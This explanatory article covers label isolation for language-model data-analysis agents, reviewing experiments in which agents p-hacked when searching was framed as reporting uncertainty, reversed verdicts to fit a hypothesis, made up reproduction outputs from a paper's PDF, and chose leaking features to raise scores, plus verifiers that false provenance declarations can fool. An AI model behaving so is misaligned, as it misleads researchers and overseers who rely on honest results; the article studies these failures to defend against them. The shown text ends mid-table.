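# Keeping outcome labels from language-model agents in automated science

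## What it means to hide outcomes from an analysis agent

A language-model agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools or running code and reading the results. Such agents now do a good deal of routine data analysis. They read a dataset's description, propose variables, write code to test them and revise their proposals based on the results. Some research systems hide the target labels, or outcomes, from these agents. Outcomes are the values the analysis tries to predict or explain for each case, such as a depression score or death in hospital. A fixed program called the runner, which contains no language model, loads the labels, computes statistics and returns the results. Kim, Rahman and colleagues (2026) call this label isolation in *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* and build it into CoDaS, their biomarker-discovery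 system.

The reason for hiding outcomes is an old worry in statistics. An analyst who can see the outcomes tends to make target-informed choices, which are decisions about features, exclusions, models or tests that the outcomes have influenced. Although each choice may be defensible, the finding still looks stronger than it would if tested in new people.

### An imagined study

Suppose 100 volunteers wear a wristband for a month and then fill in a depression questionnaire. A feature table has one row per volunteer and 200 columns of features, which are measured or constructed variables that might predict the outcome, such as average bedtime, day-to-day variation in step count, and heart rate at four in the morning. The questionnaire scores are in a separate file that the agent's process has no permission to open. The agent reads the feature table and asks for a test of variation in bedtime.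 A separate process, the runner, loads that column and the scores and returns two numbers, a correlation of 0.21 and a p-value of 0.036. The agent reads them and proposes another test.

The correlation measures how closely two columns move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. To compute the usual (Pearson) version, the runner rescales each column to mean zero and standard deviation one, multiplies the two values for each volunteer and averages the 100 products. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this far from zero if bedtime variation and depression were unrelated. Both are summary statistics, numbers computed over many cases, and neither on its own reveals anyone's score.

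Working systems split the labour in a similar way, though they differ in how much they hide. In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), which applies agents to aerospace control problems, a "proposer" module wraps the language model and a separate runner executes the configuration the model picks, but there is nothing to hide from the model. *ScienceClaw* (2026), a benchmark for scientific agents, also restricts access to data. It runs generated code in a separate process and keeps the hidden labels inside the evaluator, outside the directory where that code runs. For its house-price task, *MELD* (2026), a multi-agent research system, moves the test labels for 292 of the 1,460 houses into a private directory that only a scoring program outside the agents' workspace can read. Those 292 houses are a holdout set, cases that researchers set aside to test a finding after they have chosen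 it. The imagined study is stricter because its agent may not read any labels.

### Two hundred noise features

Suppose all 200 features are random numbers, independent of one another and of the depression scores. With 100 volunteers, a correlation is significant at the usual 0.05 level if it is further from zero than about 0.197, and one unrelated feature in twenty exceeds that threshold by chance. The runner will therefore report about 10 "significant" features, though the number varies across datasets like this, mostly between 4 and 16.

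The strongest of many chance correlations can be large. *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (Gong, Zhang and Liu, 2017) explains why. If a feature and an outcome are unrelated, normally distributed and measured on n cases, their squared correlation follows a Beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (n − 2)/2. Any single correlation therefore tends to be small, but the largest one grows with the number of features and approaches 1 when there are enough of them. For 100 cases and 200 features, the median of the largest absolute correlation is about 0.29. So half of all pure-noise datasets of this size contain a feature with at least that strong a correlation, and its p-value, calculated as if it were the only feature tested, is 0.0035 or less.

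A multiple-testing correction makes the significance threshold stricter to account for the number of tests. The simplest one, Bonferroni's, divides 0.05 by that number. With 200 tests, the p-value has to fall below 0.00025, which requires a correlation of about 0.36. If the data are pure noise, the chance of any false positive in the table is then only about one in twenty.

Suppose two agents work on this table. The first has gained access to the score file. It reads all 100 scores, computes the 200 correlations and picks the feature with the largest. The second has never seen a score, so it asks the runner for the 200 correlations and picks the feature with the largest. Both agents pick the same feature every time, because the rule "take the largest correlation" uses the scores only through those 200 numbers. Label isolation kept every row from the second agent, but its choice was as target-informed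 as the first agent's because it still received results computed from those rows.

An agent can also combine chance findings into a stronger one. If it takes the ten or so features that passed the 0.05 test, flips signs so that they all point the same way and adds them up, the sum will correlate with depression at roughly 0.6 in these 100 people. In the next 100 people the correlation will be zero on average. Correcting for 201 tests does not account for this, because the agent designed the last test after seeing the results of the other 200. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (2015) offers a better benchmark, the maximum spurious correlation, which is the best fit to pure noise over every possible set of a given number of features and every weighting of them. In the paper's gene-expression example, a procedure had selected 25 probes and reached a correlation of 0.92 with the response. That figure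 means little without knowing what correlation the best 25 probes would reach on noise.

Cross-validation also misses the error if it begins after the features have been chosen. In cross-validation the runner splits the volunteers into, say, five groups, fits a model on four of them, scores it on the fifth, and repeats this until each group has served once as the test. This guards against a model that only memorises its training cases. But the runner chose the ten features using data from all 100 volunteers, so their sum scores about 0.6 on each held-back group too. The score falls to its correct level only if the runner selects the features afresh within each set of four groups. Statisticians call this error leakage, the use of information in building or testing a model that would not legitimately be available to it.

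An agent can recover individual scores if it gets enough precise summary statistics. Each correlation gives an equation in which the known feature values, multiplied by the 100 unknown scores and averaged, equal the returned number. Two hundred such equations are more than enough to solve for 100 unknowns, so an agent that can read the feature table can work out where every volunteer stands relative to the group's mean. Rounding the correlations to two decimals does little to prevent this, because the error in each recovered score is still only about 0.03 standard deviations.

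Withholding the rows still prevents the agent from casually dropping volunteer 37 because that point worsens the fit. A runner that handles every request can also count the requests, so the multiple-testing correction can divide by the actual number.

### Older ways of hiding the answer

Scientists hid results from themselves long before agents existed, and they often hid more than a runner does. In medical trials, blinding means withholding the treatment assignments from people whom that knowledge might influence. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the commentary on a standard reporting guideline for trials, credits the first use to Benjamin Franklin, who blindfolded people so that they could not tell when he was applying mesmerism. The commentary also covers data analysts, who can bias a trial by choosing favourable time points or removing patients. Since a treatment effect is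 a relation between two columns, treatment and outcome, hiding either one hides the effect. The writing committee in *Ambulatory Care vs Overnight Hospitalization After Anterior Surgery for Cervical Radiculopathy* looked at full results for "group A" and "group B", agreed in writing on what they meant, and only then learned which group was which. *Experimental Design and Data Analysis Issues Contribute to Inconsistent Results*, a paper on the nerve disease ALS, gives a small example of what blinding can change. One experimenter measured a type of synapse without knowing the animals' genotypes and found no difference. The same person then measured the same slices again, knowing the genotypes, and found a reduction of about 20% (p = 0.0017). This is one person and one measurement, but the experimenter did not know that blinding was being studied.

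Physicists hide the answer itself. Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* describes an early case, Dunnington's measurement of the electron's charge-to-mass ratio, published in 1933. The result depended on the angle between the electron source and the detector. Dunnington asked a machinist to pick an arbitrary angle near 340 degrees and measured it accurately only after finishing the analysis. Hiding the answer helps because a cut, the rule for which events count, can often be set anywhere within a range without losing sensitivity, while the result shifts by about its statistical uncertainty. Someone who sees the result shift may choose the cut that gives the expected value. The KTeV experiment's fitting program displayed the true value multiplied by a secret +1 or −1, plus a secret constant. The random sign kept the team from knowing which way the result moved when they changed something.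 The agent in the imagined study learns both the direction and the size of the change after every proposal.

Unblinding means revealing the real result. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) allows it only if the collaboration agrees to accept whatever comes out, without changing any step of the analysis. In a 2015 essay in *Nature*, the social psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter urged other sciences to adopt blind analysis. Their version is a little looser. MacCoun explained in a Stanford Law School interview, published by Stanford News (2015), that researchers may keep analysing after they lift the blind, but must report that work as "post-blind" and less credible.

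Rubin (2008) makes the fullest case in statistics for working without outcomes, in *For objective causal inference, design trumps analysis*. The designers of a randomised trial cannot see its outcomes, because the outcomes do not exist yet. Rubin wanted researchers using existing records to work under the same restriction. They would remove the outcomes from the dataset, decide who will be compared with whom, write down the main analysis, and only then restore the outcomes. One example compares the death rates of cigarette smokers with those of cigar and pipe smokers. With the deaths hidden, the analyst divides the men into nine age groups, so that the two kinds of smoker in each group are about equally old. When the deaths are restored, the rate is about 50% higher among the cigarette smokers. Without the age groups, the data suggest nearly the opposite, so an analyst who had seen both results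 first could have chosen between them. The US General Accounting Office followed the same order with about five thousand breast-cancer cases, balancing roughly twenty background variables before looking at survival, and its results broadly agreed with those of six randomised trials.

*Flexible Yet Fair*, a Bayesian Spectacles post on blinding in experimental psychology, explains that blinding requires a data manager to blind the data and an analyst to design the analysis, and that it works by interrupting the feedback from results to analyst. In automated science, a runner takes the data manager's role, but if it returns a result after every proposal, the feedback continues.

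### How outcomes can still reach an agent

Outcome information can reach an agent by six routes: files and memory, logs and error messages, proxies among the features, other agents or people, the model's training data, and the statistics that the runner returns.

An agent may find outcome labels in files, in file or folder names, or in the memory of a shared programming session. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) examined a task that asks an agent to train the smallest possible neural network for judging positions in the game Connect-3. It reports that the setup script wrote the held-out answers into the file system where the agent worked. A submission could have read them back and scored perfectly with a network of no parameters, although the records do not establish that any agent did so. In *Agentic4PDM* (2026), a system for diagnosing faults in industrial machines, the server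 gives every uploaded file a neutral name, since the original folder path may name the fault, and drops the label column before the agents see the data. If the runner shares a programming session with the agent, the scores it loads stay in that session, where the agent can print them.

Logs are easier to overlook. When a runner crashes on a malformed entry, the error message typically includes the entry, which in the imagined study would be somebody's depression score. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes how passwords and access keys leak this way. Agent frameworks capture whatever a program prints, including errors, and place it in the model's context. Of 1,371 issues in 437 add-on "skills" for agents, 1,007 involved exposure through console logs, debug output or API responses. The paper did not look at outcome labels, but printed labels would reach the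 model in the same way. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents that query databases, adds that table and column names reveal a good deal even when a query returns no rows.

A proxy is a feature that restates the outcome or nearly determines it. In the wristband study, a second depression questionnaire would be a proxy, as would a record of antidepressant prescriptions written after the first questionnaire. Restricting access to the score file doesn't help, because the feature table contains the outcome under another name. Timing creates subtler cases. *ScienceClaw* scores several forecasts together and shows the agent the inputs to all of them, so the input to one forecast could include an observation made just after the time another has to predict. To prevent this, *ScienceClaw* spaces the starting points of forecasts in the same group at least 120 hours apart.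 Catching such cases requires provenance, the record of which source columns and times a feature was built from.

An isolated agent may also work alongside one that is not isolated. *TasteVal* (2026), which measures how well AI systems choose experiments, pairs a Researcher agent with a Coder agent. The Coder can read the test set because it scores its own submissions, but the Researcher cannot. The Researcher can follow the Coder's training metrics live and read its report folder once an experiment has finished, so the Researcher's isolation depends on what the Coder logs and reports. A human colleague who has seen the results could similarly leak information about them by suggesting "try something with sleep".

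Such a barrier cannot remove what a model learned in training. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) lists this among the limits of its own test setup, which can neither detect nor prevent the use of knowledge from datasets, or papers about them, that the model may have seen in pretraining. In pilot runs for *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), some AI analysts recalled the published findings of a well-known study of football referees instead of analysing the data they were given. Sometimes the prompt itself triggers the recall. On PMO, a set of 23 molecule-design tasks, agents typically receive a task name such as "celecoxib_rediscovery", and often the reference molecule too. *What Are LLM Agents Actually Learning on Low-Budget Molecular Optimization Benchmarks?* (2026) attributes most of the agents' apparent gain on PMO to these hints.

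The returned statistics are the only route by which designers deliberately let information about outcomes reach the agent. An agent that proposes a feature, reads a correlation and then proposes another is doing adaptive analysis, in which later questions depend on earlier answers from the same data. Bertran and colleagues note that, according to theory, such repeated questioning can overfit a dataset even when each step looks sound. How quickly this happens depends on how many questions the agent may ask and how exact the answers are. Without any returned statistics, the agent couldn't tell whether the last feature it proposed had worked.

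## How agents choose variables and tests by their effect on the result

Several experiments from 2026 measured how often agents make target-informed choices when nothing prevents them. Most gave the agent a whole dataset, including outcomes, so they show the behaviour that label isolation should limit. The frequency depends heavily on how the task is worded. Agents mostly report what the data show when given a neutral request, but when given a goal, such as a significant p-value or a high prediction score, they often reach it by picking variables or tests for their effect on the result.

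### Searching for a significant result

A specification is the full set of choices behind an estimate: which cases to include, which variables to adjust for, which model to fit and how to compute the estimate's uncertainty. Most research questions allow many reasonable specifications. P-hacking means trying several and reporting one because its result was statistically significant.

In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents choose variables and tests by their effect on the result. They used four published political-science papers with null or nearly null results, so a large effect in an agent's report would be suspicious. They wrote eight prompts, combining two framings of the research with four levels of pressure to find a significant result. Two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2-Codex, each analysed every paper ten times under every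 prompt, for a total of 640 sessions.

According to the summary in *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026), both models gave stable estimates under ordinary prompts. Their estimates also stayed stable when a prompt asked outright for significant results, which the models refused as scientific misconduct. They did not refuse when another prompt presented searching through specifications as a way of reporting uncertainty. Instead, they searched systematically and returned inflated estimates. The inflation was larger where the research design left more choices open.

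The models seem to have detected misconduct mainly by its vocabulary. This is a problem because a researcher could write the second kind of prompt in good faith. Asking how large an effect could plausibly be is normal, and it becomes p-hacking only when the paper reports the largest answer as its estimate.

A published null result doesn't prove that the true effect is zero, so some of the larger estimates could in principle be right. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) avoids this problem by simulating data with no effect. Agents with an open-ended analysis task reported a significant result in 97 of 99 such datasets, where a single test at the 0.05 level would give about five. An analyst would need to run about 76 independent tests per dataset to get a significant result that often. The agents almost never kept the original analysis when its p-value was not significant. On data from three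 real papers, they again reported significant results nearly every time.

These figures show that a reported p-value is weak evidence when an agent selects this aggressively. They don't measure how often agents select without being asked, which the ordinary-prompt sessions in the Asher experiment suggest is much rarer. *Inference after coding agents* corrects for selection by replaying the agent many times and building a new test from the replays. With enough replays, the false-positive rate fell back to 5.1%. This method treats the agent as a step in the statistical procedure, so it only works if someone can rerun the agent under the same conditions.

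Bertran and colleagues varied the instructions more finely, over 4,946 runs. Their AI analysts used Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3. Each analyst received a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate. One dataset came from the football-referee study, in which 20 of 29 human teams found significant evidence that referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. The other two came from a randomised trial of AI assistance for programmers and the American National Election Studies surveys.

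Five prompts, which the paper calls personas, set the analyst's attitude. One was neutral, a sceptical one described the hypothesis as implausible, and a third described it as plausible. The fourth told the analyst to find supporting specifications within conventional practice, and the fifth openly encouraged p-hacking. The share of runs in which the analyst declared the hypothesis supported was higher under the p-hacking persona than under the sceptical one, by 34 percentage points on the election surveys and 66 on the programming trial. Most of this difference came from the instruction to search for supporting specifications. Describing the hypothesis as plausible instead of implausible made a modest difference, which matches the human studies, where analysts' prior beliefs were only weakly related to their results.

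A separate language model audited every transcript. It rejected 21 to 23% of runs under the three personas that did not ask for a search, compared with 53% and 57% under the two that did. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the analyst, the rejection rate was 5% under the neutral prompt and 48% under the p-hacking one. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap between personas but did not close it. An auditor that checks each analysis for mistakes can correctly approve all the remaining ones without detecting that the prompt influenced which analyses appeared.

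The person running the agent can also select for a particular result. Suppose an honest agent supports a hypothesis in 30% of its runs because reasonable specifications differ. Someone who runs it ten times has a 97% chance of getting at least one supportive report, and can publish only that one. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligoric and Shah, 2026) describes a similar practice, in which researchers who use a language model to generate or label data can adjust its prompt, sampling settings or output format until they get the result they want. Keeping outcomes from the agent prevents neither practice, because the person still sees the results.

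Readers can see little of this in a finished paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested two AI scientist systems, programs that take a project from idea to written paper. They looked for data leakage and for post-hoc selection, which means running several variants and reporting whichever did best. They found several failures of varying severity, which could be detected far more reliably from the logs and code than from the papers. A more recent review of 135 AI-generated papers, by Carnegie Mellon researchers and US national laboratories, found integrity defects in 114 of them, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026). Only three of the nine agents reviewed produced any paper that passed the integrity check.

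A runner would partly help, because its log records every specification an isolated agent requests. An agent that can open the outcome file may run fifty regressions in one script and print only the best result.

### Reaching the wanted verdict with the same numbers

Agents can also leave the estimates alone and change what they conclude from them. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) told two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to choose among "alternative analytically defensible approaches" the result that "most closely aligns" with the hypothesis. Across 20 runs of each agent, the distribution of estimated effects barely changed. Claude Code still reversed its verdict, complying almost completely with the instruction to produce support. In one run, the agent loosened the significance threshold to include a p-value of 0.10. Comparing only the coefficients would have missed most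 of the prompt's effect.

Codex made its largest changes to the data and the control variables. It more often included a survey wave from 1990 and the countries Austria, Italy and Korea. The share of its analyses that controlled for multiculturalism policy fell from 66.6% to 27.6%. Its plan also more often counted the hypothesis as supported if either of two coefficients was negative and significant, in five of 20 runs under the new instruction compared with one of 20 default runs. This rule is easier to satisfy and, if the two coefficients are unrelated, roughly doubles the chance of false support, even though each test keeps its usual threshold.

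In the experiment that Balani and Panda ran themselves, the model was in much the same position as an isolated agent, because it never saw any data. It had to explain one of four fixed summaries of statistical results. One summary described a real effect, and another described an apparent effect that vanished after adjustment for the length of the responses. The other two described null results, one from a study with 120 cases and one from a study with only 24, too few to distinguish no effect from a missed one. Balani and Panda asked the model for a neutral reading, an honest one, a brutally critical one, or the most persuasive case that the findings mattered. They ran each combination of summary and instruction 30 times, for 480 responses, and a language-model judge compared every response with the correct interpretation.

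The instruction to make a persuasive positive case produced almost no false discoveries. Across the whole experiment, the judge found only five responses that presented a result as better than it was. On the 24-case study, however, all 30 responses given this instruction overstated their case, mostly by announcing a credible null result that the study could not support. Under the critical instruction, 29 of 30 responses reinterpreted the real effect as suspect, citing such things as the sample size, compared with none under the neutral instruction.

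An agent that reads only aggregates can still misreport them. A runner could prevent some of this by computing the verdict itself, using a rule written before the tests ran. Agents don't reliably write such rules unprompted. None of Codex's 20 default plans in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* had an explicit section on how it would decide.

The worst reporting failure comes from *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), in which Claude Code and Codex reran published analyses. Under normal prompts, the agents correctly reported that they could not complete some of the analyses. Under prompts that framed the task around the expected findings, both agents instead made up plausible but wrong outputs, filling the gaps with numbers from the PDF of the original paper. A supervisor who asks an agent to make sure a reproduction matches the published result is writing much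 the same prompt, perhaps without intending to bias the agent. Isolating the labels would not have helped, because the published answers were in the PDF.

### Choosing features for their score

In the experiments described so far, somebody wanted a particular conclusion. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents whose only goal was a high score. The agent builds a model to predict whether a patient will die in hospital, and can choose which features to use. One available feature is length of stay. It helps predict death, but nobody knows it until the patient has left or died, so a model that needs it can't make predictions for patients still in hospital.

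Each task therefore has a prediction time, the moment when the model would have to give its answer. Every feature has an availability label, which is 1 if the feature's value exists by the prediction time and 0 if it arrives later. Selecting any feature labelled 0 counts as leakage. LeakBench applies this to three datasets:

- MIMIC-IV, a hospital database with 430,731 adult admissions, of which 2.0% ended in death. The prediction time is 24 hours after admission, so early laboratory results are available, while later results, procedures and length of stay are not.
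- Records of 1.79 million admissions to 12 Chinese hospitals, with 0.52% mortality. The prediction time is admission, and the records mark which diagnoses were already present then.
- A synthetic set of hospital records, with about 8% mortality, into which the researchers built the leaks themselves. Most of the controlled tests use this one.

A leaderboard of AUROC scores would give little warning of the leak. AUROC, the usual score for such models, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor. On MIMIC-IV, the late-arriving features raised AUROC by only 0.07 but raised another score, AUPRC, by 0.38. AUPRC measures the share of patients flagged as high-risk who die, averaged over stricter and looser settings of the flag. When only one patient in fifty dies, a model can rank most pairs correctly while survivors still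 make up most of the top of its list. Leaking features move the patients who died to the top, which raises AUPRC a lot and AUROC only a little.

A search procedure that doesn't use a language model can also select leaking features. Bao and colleagues ran greedy forward selection, which starts with no features, tries each one in turn, keeps whichever raises the validation score most, and repeats until it meets a stopping rule. On the synthetic task, it selected every leaking feature in all ten runs, adding the first at about the third step on average. With AUPRC as the objective, it still selected all the leaks, and just as early.

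The isolated agent in the wristband study picked the largest correlation using only the numbers that a runner returned. Forward selection also needs only such numbers, so hiding the label rows would have changed nothing.

An ordinary holdout set would not have caught the error either, because hospitals complete the records after the stay is over, so length of stay still predicts death in every new batch. Noise features like those in the wristband study, by contrast, fail when tested on new people. The hospital model fails only in use, when the length of stay is not yet recorded. To measure how much the leaking features contributed, Bao and colleagues refitted each model without them. On the synthetic task, the AUPRC of the forward-selection model fell from 0.47 to 0.29. On the Chinese hospital data, a small language model, Qwen2.5 14B, chose features that gave an AUPRC of 0.28, which fell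 to 0.14 after the refit.

### What a plain instruction changes

Bao and colleagues then gave the synthetic task to language-model agents under four conditions. Each agent inspected the data with Python and committed to a set of features and a model. In condition A, the researchers asked for the highest AUROC and did not mention a prediction time. Condition B added a rule to predict at admission and use no later information. Condition C added a warning that a verifier would check for leakage. In condition D, the verifier ran and returned its findings, so the agent could revise its choice. Each language model had ten runs per condition, and the table counts the runs that used a leaking feature.

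| Condition | DeepSeek V3, August 2026 | GPT-4o, August 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: highest score, no time rule | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| B: explicit admission-time rule | 9/10 | 4/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| C: rule and warning | 5/10 | 0/10 | not run | not run |
| D: verifier feedback | 0/10 | 0/10 | not run | not run |

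Without a time rule, all four models leaked every time. Four smaller models that the researchers ran on their own machines also did, whether or not the prompt emphasized accuracy. With the explicit rule, the August models still leaked often, but the September models never did.

Bao and colleagues kept full logs of the September runs, but only summaries survive from August. In a first September batch with DeepSeek, the program could not parse the output of many runs, so the researchers ran a second batch with eight steps instead of five and treated it as the main one. The readable runs of the first batch showed the same pattern, with leaks in 3 of 3 under condition A and 0 of 8 under condition B. The models, their programming interfaces and parts of the test program all changed between August and September, so the improvement can't be attributed to newer models alone. Even with no leaks in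 ten runs, the true leak rate could be as high as 31%, by the paper's 95% interval.

Claude Fable 5.1 did not leak in any of its three runs under either condition. It first confirmed that the leaking features would raise AUROC, then left them out because they would not exist at admission. An earlier Claude model had leaked in all four of its unconstrained runs, but on a different version of the task, so comparing the two results does not show improvement. Three runs per condition is a very small sample, but it does show that an agent can apply the missing rule without being given it.

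Bao and colleagues call the behaviour reward hacking but attribute no intent to the agents, and their results support this. Under condition A, the agents did what the prompt asked. It rewarded a high score and set no time limit on the information they could use, so the fault lay in the incomplete objective. Forward selection, which cannot have intentions, made the same choices. DeepSeek V3 is a harder case under condition B because it used later information in nine of ten runs despite an instruction not to. Even so, the counts cannot show whether it ignored the rule or failed to work out which columns the rule excluded.

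The difference affects what a system designer should try first. If the problem is an incomplete objective, completing it should help, and there is fairly good evidence that it now does. The two September models went from leaking in 20 of 20 runs to none after one added rule. Qwen2.5 14B dropped the invalid features from its model of the Chinese hospital data once the prompt told it to predict at admission. In Balani and Panda's experiment, the neutral instruction led to a factual error in one of 120 responses. Asking explicitly for honesty did no better, with four errors in 120, all on the study that was too small.

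An instruction to use only data available at admission works only if the agent can tell which columns were recorded later. In some unconstrained runs, Bao and colleagues changed the column names to opaque codes or to names that sounded like admission data, such as "severity index" for length of stay. Qwen2.5 14B leaked in three of five runs with the original names and in all five usable runs with the changed ones. The sample is tiny, but clear names may have sometimes helped the agent recognize columns it should avoid. Many real datasets have columns with names like "f_03", and an agent without a data dictionary could break the admission-time rule while trying to follow it.

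Findings about language models also go out of date quickly. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They classed 22 of the findings as expired, meaning that a fifth or less of the original effect remained. Six of the eleven findings on sycophancy and deception had expired, including the tendency to abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it. But models' tendency to fit their praise to the user's preference had grown stronger. The Asher and Bertran experiments used models that are now several releases old, and a repeat in December 2026 might well find better behavior. It could also find worse behavior in some areas, since a more capable agent can search more specifications in the same time.

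### Checking where a feature came from

Because a plain instruction can fail unnoticed, LeakBench also contains a provenance verifier, a fixed program that checks each feature's origin. For an original column, it looks up the availability label. For a constructed feature, it looks up every source column and takes the lowest label among them. A "composite risk" score built from age, blood pressure and length of stay is therefore labelled 0, because length of stay is labelled 0. If the agent does not declare where a constructed feature came from, the verifier treats the feature as unavailable and the submission fails. This rule caught an early Claude run that had included a leaking variable in some engineered counts.

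A filter that looks for forbidden names is much weaker than the provenance verifier. In the renaming test with forward selection, the filter caught the leak in all ten runs with the original names and in none with changed names. The verifier caught it every time, and it made no errors on 90 labelled submissions that included disguised and combined features.

The verifier's feedback also affects whether the agent removes leaks. In a small test with Qwen2.5 14B, with three runs per variant, the agent started from a leaking submission and could revise it. Telling it to try again, or only that it had failed, did not help. When it was told the principle that a feature must exist by the prediction time, the agent removed all the leaks after one round in every run. Naming the offending features worked equally well and left a somewhat better model, because the agent sometimes dropped valid features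 too when working from the principle. On the synthetic task, a fixed program that deletes the flagged features and refits the model removed the leak in all ten runs, so giving the agent feedback was not strictly necessary there.

The availability check uses only the origin and timing of the features, so it can be done before a runner loads any labels. It also covers a gap that label isolation leaves open. CoDaS, for instance, combines isolation with a step that rejects proxies. LeakBench's full audit also checks, among other things, whether predicted risks match observed death rates and whether the model works at each hospital individually. It reports the checks separately because Bao and colleagues expected that agents would be tempted to optimise a single overall score.

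The check depends on accurate information. People have to decide when each column becomes available, and clinicians have not yet independently reviewed those labels for the two real datasets. The verifier also does not check for errors in the outcome's own definition or timing, and it misses leakage from preparatory steps, such as rescaling a column using every patient in the dataset, unless the agent declares the result as a new feature. Most importantly, it does not test whether the agent's declarations are true. A leaking feature passed in all ten runs when the researchers submitted it with a false declaration that named only valid sources. LeakBench offers a partial solution for agents that write code, which is to extract the provenance from the code that built the feature and compare it with the declaration.

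## A biomarker system that isolates its labels: CoDaS

Unlike the agents in LeakBench, those in CoDaS cannot read the outcomes. Researchers at Google and academic partners built CoDaS to search wearable-sensor data for candidate biomarkers, which are measurements that track a health condition. Kim (2026) describes the system for Google Research in *An AI tool for prioritizing candidate biomarkers from wearable sensor data*, using a newer name, the Biomarker Discovery Framework.

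Kim and colleagues ran CoDaS separately on three datasets. The Digital Wellbeing study (DWB) followed 7,497 US adults, who wore Fitbits and shared their phone-use logs for about four weeks. Its outcome is the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire with scores from 0 to 24. GLOBEM has 704 records from 497 students at the University of Washington, some of whom took part in more than one year. Its outcome is the PHQ-4, a four-question screen with scores from 0 to 12. WEAR-ME combines wearable data with fasting blood tests from 1,078 adults. Its outcome is insulin resistance, in which the body's cells do not respond properly to insulin. *Insulin resistance prediction from wearables and routine blood biomarkers* (Metwally and Heydari, 2025) describes this condition as a major precursor of type 2 diabetes. WEAR-ME measures it with HOMA-IR, which is fasting glucose multiplied by fasting insulin and divided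 by a constant.

### One candidate's route through the system

The top candidate on DWB was sleep-duration variability, or how much the length of a person's main sleep changes from night to night.

First, a loading program reads the raw files, including the PHQ-8 scores, and removes the scores from the pool of possible features. The Scout, a language-model agent, then identifies the outcome from a profile of the dataset's columns, missing values and time structure. It can learn that the outcome is the PHQ-8 and how many people have a score, but not what anyone scored.

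The Literature and Hypotheses agents search published papers and propose features that make physiological sense. Here they proposed measures of irregular sleep, which earlier studies had linked to depression. In the first round, these agents have received no results computed from the DWB scores. The system computes each of these measures from the sleep records alone, producing one value per person.

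A runner then starts in a separate process, loads the PHQ-8 scores and computes a Spearman correlation, which is the ordinary correlation applied to ranks instead of raw values. The correlation for sleep-duration variability was 0.252. The system adjusts the p-values for all the features in that round using the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the features that pass. A second runner fits prediction models. The agents receive only summary statistics. Kim and colleagues give the direction of a correlation and the range of its p-value as examples.

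Two more agents interpret the statistical and prediction results, and a Critic agent looks for weak assumptions and unresolved gaps. If it finds any, the system can run another round using the results so far. On DWB, the system ran four rounds, with three cycles of literature search and interpretation. It stopped when successive rounds produced largely the same candidates.

A runner with the labels loaded next put sleep-duration variability through the validation battery of eleven statistical checks. The language-model agents then receive the verdicts. The Critic looks for leakage, confounding and other artefacts, while a Defender agent argues for keeping the candidate. Neither needs to see anyone's score. Other agents then look for a biological mechanism and judge how new the finding is.

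The agents receive the exact results at the writing stage. A program compiles a Fact Sheet of every number the report may use, and the writing agents are instructed to copy from it. Another program compares each draft section with the sheet and corrects common errors, but only where the wrong number is within a factor of three of the right one. A final consistency check covers the whole document. These steps address invented numbers, but they would not stop an agent from drawing too favourable a conclusion from correct ones, as Claude Code did when it reversed its verdict though the estimates had barely changed.

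### Six safeguards

Label isolation is the fourth of six safeguards against leakage in CoDaS:

1. At loading, a program removes the target and its direct clinical proxies from the pool of candidate features. For HOMA-IR the proxies include fasting glucose, and for the PHQ-4 they include the BDI-II, a longer depression questionnaire.
2. An overlap analysis compares every candidate with every excluded variable. If the Spearman correlation is stronger than 0.85 in either direction, the system removes the candidate as a disguised copy.
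3. Prediction scores come only from five-fold cross-validation that never puts the same participant in both the training and the test group. The system tunes model settings inside the training groups.
4. Only the runners load the target labels, in isolated subprocesses. The agents that generate hypotheses, build features or search the literature never receive them.
5. Human experts may comment on mechanisms and plausibility, and may suggest ways to transform features when the search stalls. They cannot see the raw data, the models' scores or individual predictions while giving feedback.
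6. A construct-overlap test compares each surviving candidate with established clinical instruments and with the other candidates. Near-duplicates appear in the report but do not count twice.

The overlap analysis needs the labels, because the target is one of the excluded variables. Kim and colleagues assign this analysis to the Critic agent. To keep the labels isolated, a runner has to compute the correlations and give the Critic only the results.

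Kim and colleagues hide model scores from the human experts to keep the outcome labels from influencing which features are selected. But the agents do most of the selecting, and they receive results computed from the labels after every round. The experts can also learn about the labels indirectly, because an expert who hears that the search has stalled learns that the features tried so far did not predict the outcome well.

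The cross-validation rule covers tuning model settings but does not mention choosing features, so it may allow the error that inflated the noise features' score in the wristband study.

### Eleven checks

Every candidate that passes the first statistical screen goes through the battery.

| Check | What the candidate must do | What the check guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | Correlate with the outcome among held-out participants | A chance finding in the discovery group |
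| Permutation | Beat the correlations from 1,000 random shuffles of the labels | A p-value that is too small because the feature has an unusual distribution |
| Bootstrap | Keep its direction across 1,000 random resamples of the data | An unstable direction |
| Leave-one-out | Keep its direction without any single participant | Dependence on one unusual person |
| Subgroup consistency | Hold within parts of the cohort | A pattern that appears only when different groups are mixed |
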